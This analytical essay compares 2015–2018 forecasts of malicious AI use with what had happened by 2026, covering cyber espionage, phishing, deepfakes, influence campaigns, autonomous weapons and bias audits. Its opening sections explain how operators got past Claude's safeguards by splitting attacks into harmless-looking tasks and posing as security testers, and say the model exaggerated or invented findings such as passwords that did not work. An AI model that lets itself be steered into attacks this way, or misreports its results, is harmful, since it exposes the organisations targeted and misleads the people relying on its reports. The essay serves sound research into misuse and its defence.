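In early 2018 nobody had publicly documented a criminal or state attack that used AI, although 62 per cent of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within 12 months. A largely automated attack took much longer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

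The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences.

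Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Most of the tools were ordinary, freely available security programs, so the new element was their coordination.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details. It sells AI for cyber defence, so it has some interest in showing how powerful its models are, but it had no obvious reason to invent the model's embarrassing mistakes.

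Brundage and colleagues made an unusually specific prediction in 2018. They expected attackers to use AI to produce many versions of a malicious program and keep the ones that went undetected on VirusTotal, a website that checks an uploaded file against more than 60 security tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian state espionage, that did almost exactly this. Its agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt any detected program until it passed. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

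The scenario of automated searches for software flaws has also come true. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. However, in the hacking cases Anthropic reported up to August 2026, attackers had used its less capable models.

### Do attackers still need skill?

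If AI replaces skilled labour, an attacker's own ability should matter less than it used to. The best evidence on this comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model had helped and the actual or potential harm.

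Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The median account used AI for 16 attack techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-funded professional group five years earlier. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

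These results support the cost argument, but the sample was not random because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Better detection may also explain some of the increase. The score measures how worrying an account looked, which is weak evidence of whether the attacks worked.

Attackers mostly used AI for preparation. Sixty-nine per cent used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had some of the highest risk scores. AI had therefore made attacks much easier to prepare, but most attackers still carried out the difficult later stages without it.

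Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it secret, show how the range of targets can grow. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there. Nobody would pay people to read that much code, but the search used an ordinary scanning program, so AI was only partly responsible. Anthropic also describes an affiliate who broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

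### Tailored phishing and cloned voices

To illustrate phishing, Brundage and colleagues invented a woman named Jackie, who manages a security robot and likes model trains. Software works out her hobby from her online profile and shows her an advertisement for a train set. The brochure she requests infects her computer, and the attackers steal her password for the robot. The idea already had some support. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a program that tailored tweets to each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the links.

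By 2026 the Russian group had automated nearly the whole process. AI researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to improve the instructions. Such phishing was clearly in regular use by 2025, but it is hard to say when it became common, because a well-written email carries no reliable sign of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

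Fraud using synthetic voices arrived sooner. The 2018 paper stated that there was no obvious reason why a synthetic voice could not become indistinguishable from a real one. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the head of a British energy company had transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer believed software had imitated the voice. By March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission was warning families about callers who used a relative's cloned voice to fake an emergency.

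The authors also suggested that software might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person on a video call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video meeting with fake versions of senior colleagues. The authors described the method well but thought of impersonation mostly as a way to break into computer systems or spread disinformation. None of their scenarios involved a scammer imitating a child's voice to ask a parent for money.

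### Drones and homemade weapons

The Islamic State was already carrying out attacks with commercial drones flown by human pilots when Brundage and colleagues predicted that autonomy would let one person attack with many drones. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to have the advantage for some time, because anyone can buy a drone and few places other than sites such as airports and military bases can afford good defences.

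The Russia–Ukraine war has since made cheap armed drones a standard military weapon, but the experts were mainly worried about small groups. Anthropic describes one such group, a team of people in Russia, probably freelancers, who from May 2026 used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones were meant to choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm flew.

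The company found four groups developing weapons software, all of which already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. One, in northern Yemen, test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had failed. The 2018 paper predicted that AI would give unskilled people the abilities of skilled ones. These groups instead used it to replace programmers, while hardware and engineering experience remained scarce. Their cases fit the version of the cost argument in which other expenses still limit attackers.

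### Forged video

Deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's, appeared before the paper was finished. In late 2017, Reddit users began sharing pornography with other people's faces added. Brundage and colleagues gave this one paragraph, calling it an early sign that people might stop trusting video and praising Reddit and other sites for cracking down. They did not discuss the harm to the women in the videos.

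The experts worried mainly about the political effects of forged recordings. A convincing forgery might show a leader making an inflammatory speech, and once people knew such forgeries existed, a guilty politician could dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the first large count, however, found that 96 per cent of the 14,678 deepfake videos it identified online were pornographic. Fewer than 600 were of any other kind, including jokes and films. Most of the victims then were famous women. A year later Sensity, the detection software company that had published the count under its earlier name, Deeptrace, reported that users of a single service on the messaging app Telegram had created and shared fake nude pictures of more than 100,000 women, most of them private individuals.

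A count of forged videos does not measure their harm, because one released the day before an election could in theory matter more than thousands of others. Forgers had many chances in the elections of 2024. In January a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intention to deceive in half of the cases they examined. Campaigns had used AI for tasks such as translating a candidate's speeches. In the deceptive cases, they judged that similar material would have been cheap to produce without AI.

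The 78 cases came from a list kept by journalists and did not include every forgery. Still, a reader who relied on the 2018 report would have prepared for a crisis of trust in politics and been surprised by the abuse of schoolgirls and former girlfriends. The report's definition of malicious use was broad enough to include this abuse, since it covered any deliberate attack on an individual's security. The subject was probably overlooked because the invited experts specialized in weapons, terrorism and hacking, and apparently none worked with victims of sexual abuse.

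### Influence campaigns

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that software would run large numbers of fake accounts, tailor falsehoods to voters in swing districts and flood public discussion with noise. At the time, people controlled many fake accounts by hand or with very simple programs. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models, and by 2026 Anthropic had described several that closely matched the paper's scenarios.

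A technology company in Istanbul sold a service that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The service used census data and millions of voter records to target political and social divisions in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Customers could set the number of artificial views for each target, such as a politician's account.

One man in a rural district of Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. He wanted them to be simple enough for villagers with limited literacy, and a program converted them into video.

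Four people working for or with Russian state media used Claude to translate and rewrite material for audiences in Moldova, Latin America and Africa. Anthropic thought each of them produced far more than one employee could have managed alone.

Propaganda has plainly become easier to produce, but the difficulty of finding an audience has not fallen nearly as much. Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian network had reached real communities or the Bangladeshi videos had spread beyond the accounts that posted them. A matching post from the Russian operation had about 2,000 views.

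AI could help write the material, but some operators still depended on established outlets or paid promotion to spread it. Russian state outlets published the rewritten material through channels that already had audiences, and it went on air at least once. An Iranian network, which Anthropic linked to a state propaganda office, paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

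Audience figures are also weak evidence of persuasion. Brundage and colleagues feared that AI would learn enough about people to send each of them the right message at the right moment. Anthropic's evidence shows what the operators produced and where some of it appeared, but it doesn't show whether the material changed anyone's mind.

### GPT-2 as a test of caution

Brundage and colleagues also asked AI researchers to consider publishing less. They suggested assessing the risks of a result before releasing it, and letting people use a powerful system through its owner's computers without giving them a copy. Three members of the group worked at OpenAI, which soon had a chance to try this.

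In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Some added that secrecy would hinder academics who wanted to study the risks, and that others would soon build the same thing.

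They were right about the last point. In August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 probably prevented very little, because anyone could download an equivalent model from August 2019 onward and no wave of automated propaganda followed. GPT-2's articles went off topic so often that correcting them may have taken a propagandist as long as writing them.

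But the fears fairly described how people would use better models. The man in Bangladesh was mass-producing false news with AI a few years later, and AI-written phishing is now routine. OpenAI was right about how language models would be misused but expected it too soon. The critics were right about GPT-2, though any who concluded that language models would never be useful to propagandists were wrong.

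The episode also gave companies practice in controlling access. In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, and most leading models have worked this way since. This lets companies notice misuse and ban the people responsible, and it is why outsiders know about most of the operations described here. But it has gaps. Criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks, and a Chinese military researcher who was writing targeting software ran a separate model on an internal network, where outsiders cannot count what happens.

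### Grades for the six scenarios

The table judges timing against the report's own horizon, which ended in February 2023.

| Scenario | First at scale | Occurrence | Mechanism | Timing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | By 2025 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, since AI text is hard to detect | High, as expected |
| Voice impersonation | About 2023 | Yes | Yes | On time | Higher than expected, because of fraud |
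| Automated hacking | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Over two years late | High, as expected |
| Attacks with commercial drones | Before 2018 | Yes | Partly, since people flew the drones | Already happening | Still open |
| Forged video | By 2019 | Yes | Partly, since most of it was sexual | On time | Politics too high, sexual abuse too low |
| Automated influence campaigns | 2024 | Yes | Partly, since few reached large audiences | About a year late | Lower than expected so far |

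The score of six out of six for occurrence overstates the authors' foresight. Some of their scenarios were already happening on a small scale, as they acknowledged, and criminals were almost certain to adopt a useful technology. The authors deserve more credit for explaining how AI would help them. A bank that read the cost argument in 2018 could have worked out that fraudsters would soon target its ordinary customers with the kind of personalized scams they had previously reserved for executives.

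### Biological weapons

Brundage and colleagues mentioned biology only as a source of lessons. Biologists have long had to decide which dangerous findings to publish, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. None of the scenarios involved AI helping someone make a pathogen, although one workshop participant came from an organisation that works to reduce biological risk.

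The five-year horizon partly excuses this, since no AI system of 2018 could have talked a user through a laboratory procedure. Yet the cost argument applies to biology as much as to hacking, because a shortage of trained people helps protect the public from biological weapons. The authors had the reasoning they needed to see the danger but did not apply it to biology.

AI companies now treat the danger of their models helping people make biological weapons as one of the most serious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and that its latest models had stronger restrictions on such work, according to WDBO.

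A blocked request is much weaker evidence than an attempted attack, because it does not show that the person could make a weapon or even intended to. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a chatbot's advice only partly replaces. How much that advice reduces the overall difficulty is still uncertain, and the answer matters more here than in any of the six scenarios because a single success could kill a very large number of people.

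## Historical analogies and autonomous weapons

Two well-known statements of the period used older weapons to predict what armies would do with AI. In July 2015 AI researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, would spread as the Kalashnikov rifle had. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology and concluded that preventing its expanded military use was "likely impossible".

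Both were right that armies would want the technology and that governments would struggle to restrain it. The comparisons were much less useful for predicting its form, when it would arrive and who would benefit. In the best-documented cases up to December 2026, a person still chose or approved the target, though approval could take only seconds.

### The rifle and the aeroplane

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) came out at a major AI conference. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban. The signatories argued in four steps:

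1. Armies could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", at least as far as the technology was concerned.
2. If any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable".
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them.
4. They would then reach the black market, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group.

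The signatories therefore wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". They had used the rifle to illustrate what would happen without a treaty, and they cited older treaties as evidence that one was possible. Chemists and biologists had backed treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists had backed bans on nuclear weapons in space and on lasers designed to blind people.

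Allen and Chan wrote for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA. They compared the technologies on how destructive, expensive and complex they were, and on how far civilian and military uses overlapped. They thought aircraft were the best guide to the appeal of AI to armed forces. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. But in 1911 an Italian pilot bombed Ottoman troops in Libya, and within a few years every major army had aircraft. Allen and Chan thought governments could manage an arms race even where nobody could prevent it, as the nuclear powers had managed theirs.

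The two statements conflict less than they seem to. "Expanded military use" includes logistics and intelligence analysis, whereas the signatories wanted to ban only one kind of weapon. An army could use AI for almost everything else and still have people choose the targets. Allen and Chan's prediction was also so broad that it was likely to come true, so they deserve less credit for it than if they had predicted that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail.

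### Objections at the time

Britain's government said in 2015 that existing law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Supporters of a ban replied that these duties apply to people, and that it is unclear who has broken the law when a machine picks the wrong target.

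Others thought machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had argued for years that a robot does not panic or take revenge, and can hold its fire because it does not have to protect its own life. Evan Ackerman made a similar case in *IEEE Spectrum* within days of the letter, adding that no treaty would keep people from building such weapons.

Arkin's argument concerns the error rate per attack, but the number of mistaken killings also depends on how many attacks there are. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack as a soldier, but its low cost leads an army to attack ten times as often, mistaken killings rise fivefold (0.5 × 10). The signatories had this problem in mind when they said that replacing soldiers with machines lowers the threshold for going to war.

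The third objection, which JASON also raised, was that "autonomous" covered very different systems. Since about 1980 warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence analysts, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this kind in 2015. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Read literally, the letter's definition covered weapons that armed forces had owned for decades, so it depended on the words "offensive" and "meaningful" to exclude the acceptable ones. This objection has aged best of the three, because nearly every dispute about the cases since then has been about the definition.

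### Weapons that find their own targets

The first widely reported case came from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating troops a year earlier with drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that any Kargu-2 had struck without a person operating it, or that one had killed anyone, but many newspapers reported that a robot had killed people autonomously for the first time. The manufacturer said that an operator always makes the decision to strike.

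The evidence from Ukraine is much better, but the drones there do less on their own. A pilot flies a small drone toward the front, sees a vehicle on the video feed and marks it. In what engineers call terminal guidance, software on the drone then tracks the marked object and steers for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to use autonomous guidance because, as with phishing, the cost that matters is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war for the American think tank CSIS, wrote in 2025 that it raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100, a plain drone costs about $3,300 per hit at a 15 per cent success rate, and a guided one costs $800 at 75 per cent. No commander short of drones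 would voluntarily give up that saving, and better enemy jamming increases it.

Terminal guidance does not meet the 2015 letter's definition of autonomous weapons, because a person chooses each target. The signatories excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. But software that can follow one tank needs only a reliable way of recognising tanks to find targets itself. Saker, a Ukrainian company, said in 2023 that its drones had already attacked vehicles on a small scale without an operator.

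| System | Who chooses the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ships' guns and the Harpy | The machine, within a class of military objects | Confirmed, and decades old |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Possibly the machine | The UN panel reported the capability; its use without an operator is alleged |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | A person, after which the machine completes the attack | Confirmed and common |
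| Saker's drones in Ukraine | The machine | The maker's own statement |

In November 2026 activists still spoke only of "some select instances" of drones striking independently, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that use was not yet widespread. Activists have every reason to emphasise such cases, so the fact that they claimed only a few is fairly good evidence that fully autonomous attacks on people were not yet routine. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported activists' claim that armies had tested or used these weapons in both Ukraine and Gaza, but gave no details that an outsider could check.

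Such claims are hard to check. A drone may have one mode that needs an operator and another that does not, and the wreckage seldom shows which was in use. Armies also have little reason to admit using the autonomous mode, so the confirmed cases are a minimum.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, it scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army knew from a sample that about one in ten had been marked by mistake. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

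At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 people on the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If one in ten was a mistake, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list, and checking that the target was male would have caught very few of them. These figures are illustrations, since the army did not attack everyone on the list and the officers were describing the first weeks of the war.

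Israel's military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to see the system or its records. Israel's use of software to help produce targets is well established. The claim that human checks were minimal is an allegation, although several people with direct experience made it.

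If the officers are right, something close to what the signatories feared happened without an autonomous weapon. The signatories had imagined quadcopters that search for people "meeting certain pre-defined criteria". Lavender applied the criteria, and pilots in ordinary aircraft dropped the bombs. A treaty requiring a person to approve each strike could still leave all of this legal, unless it also specified how much time and information that person must have.

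The analogy with rifles probably made the role of targeting software harder to foresee, because a rifle is an object that someone can hold, count or smuggle. Targeting software does the work of an intelligence office, and its effect on a war depends on how many people it suggests as targets and how carefully humans review those names. Allen and Chan's study was broad enough to include such software, since they expected AI to change intelligence work as well as weapons.

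### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked them to start negotiating rules by the end of 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that more than 100 states at a conference in Geneva that November wanted new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia rejected any negotiation. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

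Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the draft text changed overnight. Around two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had disappeared. Under the final text, a group of experts is to report in 2028, which leaves open whether the result will be binding. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies described the outcome in much the same way.

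The argument that existing law is enough had also survived. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that the United States largely favoured letting each state set its own controls in line with the laws of war. During the week of talks, delegates added wording under which a new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Eleven years of conflict have not shown whether that law is adequate. In Gaza, for instance, it plainly requires precautions before an attack, but governments still disagree about whether hurriedly approving a machine's suggestion counts as one.

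The failure in Geneva fits Allen and Chan's prediction, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the convention's consensus rule lets one state block a treaty that every other state would sign. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs met the same obstacle and negotiated their treaties outside the convention, in 1997 and 2008. Løvold expects campaigners against autonomous weapons to do the same.

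Those treaties also show the limits of a ban. Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and by early 2026 five countries that border Russia had left it because they wanted mines for their own defence. The ban on blinding lasers, which the signatories cited, has held since 1995, but few armies had much use for such lasers. By contrast, terminal guidance makes a cheap drone several times more effective. The historical record therefore supports the claim that governments rarely give up a weapon that would help them in a war they expect to fight, which is a narrower claim than "likely impossible".

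A forecast like this can help bring about its own outcome. A state with a veto can block a treaty partly because it believes that no treaty is possible. Allen and Chan were writing for an agency of a government that later opposed binding rules, though no evidence shows that their study influenced that position.

### A supplier's refusal

The signatories had hoped that researchers would refuse to build autonomous weapons, just as most chemists do not work on chemical weapons. Many researchers did tell Zhang and colleagues that they opposed work on autonomous weapons. In 2026 Anthropic put a refusal of this kind to the test.

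Anthropic sold its Claude models for national security work, but its contracts prohibited using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. A week later he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

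The courts have divided over this. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an over-restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

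Hegseth's demand concerned who decides which lawful uses are allowed, so the dispute does not show that the department planned to let Claude select targets. Anthropic did not permanently reject weapons that select their own targets, but said that AI was not yet reliable enough for them. That also counts against the idea that machines already make fewer mistakes than soldiers. But the episode supports Allen and Chan's view of incentives. When Anthropic kept a limit on military use, its largest potential military customer tried to remove it as a supplier, which Anthropic says cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

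The nuclear comparison would have been a poor guide here. The American government paid for the first atomic bombs, owned them and controlled the knowledge behind them, but in 2026 it had to bargain with a private company over contract terms. Allen and Chan had identified the overlap between civilian and military uses as an important feature of AI, and that overlap explains the dispute better than any of their four historical cases.

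### Assassins, terrorists and states

The most vivid depiction of the early fears was *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in 2017. In it, swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to identify and kill politicians and students, and nobody can find out who sent the drones.

No publicly confirmed attack resembles this. The closest assassination is probably the November 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist. The *New York Times* reported that Israeli agents killed him with a machine gun mounted on a parked truck. Software corrected the aim for the truck's recoil and the delay in the satellite link, but a person far away identified him and fired. A state carried out the killing, with a single expensive weapon. Terrorists and criminals have also used drones, but people flew them.

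| Prediction | Occurrence | Mechanism | Timing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons will be feasible (2015) | Yes | Yes | On time | High |
| A global arms race will follow (2015) | Yes | Partly, since war and jamming drove much of it | No date given | High |
| They will be cheap and everywhere (2015) | Partly, since most cheap drones still need a person | Yes for the low cost | No date given | Still open |
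| Terrorists and assassins will use them (2015) | Still open | Still open | No date given | Lower than expected so far |
| Nobody can prevent expanded military use of AI (2017) | Yes | Yes | No date given | High |

The race is visible in official plans. On 30 September 2026 the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread robotic systems through the American armed forces, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). The command is due to start work in late 2027, but Weeks (2026) notes in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that Congress still has to approve it.

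The absence of autonomous weapons among terrorists is weak evidence against the signatories' prediction. The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov in 1949, and for years the rifle spread mainly because Moscow supplied its allies and let them make copies. The large black market came later, from the stocks that states had built up. If autonomous weapons follow the same path, states should use them widely first, and that had not happened by late 2026. The analogy helps predict the order of events but not their timing. Twelve years passed between the Hague declaration and the first bombing from an aeroplane, while the rifle took decades to reach most of its eventual users.

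Historical analogies were most useful for predicting incentives, which have changed little. A general in 1911 and a drone commander in 2026 both wanted a cheap way to hit an enemy who was hard to reach, and both governments feared that a rival would get it first. The analogies were poor guides to the form the technology would take, since nothing about a rifle or an aeroplane suggests a database used to generate lists of people to target, which an officer then approves.

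Some historical analogies also gave poor guidance on who would gain from autonomous weapons. Allen and Chan expected large, rich armed forces to benefit first and poorer ones to follow as prices fell. Instead Ukraine, which had far less money than Russia, became a leader in cheap guided drones, and a Turkish company made the weapon that caused the alarm over Libya. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) came closer by asking how military inventions spread. It compared AI with the combustion engine, another technology with many uses, and reasoned that if commercial companies led its development, armies everywhere would get it quickly and the first to adopt it would not keep their lead for long. Ukrainian workshops that build drones from consumer parts fit this well. The engine analogy worked better because it rested on a specific cause, civilian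 manufacture, that readers could already check in 2018.

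## Observation of deployed systems

People who audited AI products already in use could count errors instead of relying on analogy. Two audits shaped the debate about bias. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica tested a score that courts use to predict reoffending, and in 2018 two researchers tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Both found problems that have lasted, and the 2018 researchers also warned about false accusations before any such case was publicly known.

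Observation was a weaker guide to which risks mattered most. Researchers who studied deployed systems tended to find harms with an identifiable victim or a measurable gap between groups, and they could learn little about products that did not exist yet. By 2026, two of the most prominent harms involved people who confide in chatbots and lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings. Only a few specialists had pointed to anything similar before 2020.

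### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested the scores against later arrests. They used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Their main comparison covered 7,214 people.

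| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows, which show that the score's mistakes tended to hurt black defendants and help white ones. Northpointe replied by pointing to the third row, which shows that defendants rated higher-risk reoffended about equally often in both groups, so a judge could read the rating the same way for everyone.

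Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation connects the two sides' figures:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates higher risk. In the formula, *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates lower risk. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If *v* were 60 per cent and *m* were 40 per cent for both groups, the false positive rate would still be 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. This gap is 16 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

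Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions. A given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not reoffend should also be the same in each group. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof applies to human judges as much as to software.

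*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial way out, because the proofs apply the competing conditions to the same thing, either the scores or the ratings based on them. COMPAS produces both, so its maker could design scores that mean the same in each group and ratings that err equally often. But by Chouldechova's formula, a higher-risk rating would then be correct less often for white defendants than for black ones, so somebody still has to decide which kind of equality matters. Chouldechova suggests considering what the rating is used for. If it brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positives mean that one group suffers more undeserved punishment, whereas in some programmes a high score brings extra help.

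ProPublica's data also had problems. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51 per cent includes that bias. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year files, which inflated the reoffending rates. The error rates in the first two rows are barely affected, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. ProPublica also claimed that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score even after allowing for age and criminal record. That claim is less secure because it relied on a simple assumption about how the score uses age, which later researchers disputed.

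American courts kept using such scores. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as they also received written warnings about its limits. In 2020 Californians voted down a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. During the campaign, some civil-rights groups objected that the assessments were biased.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini began studying facial analysis software after it had trouble detecting her face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that label a face male or female. The test used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist confirmed each person's skin type. The table gives the error rates.

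| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

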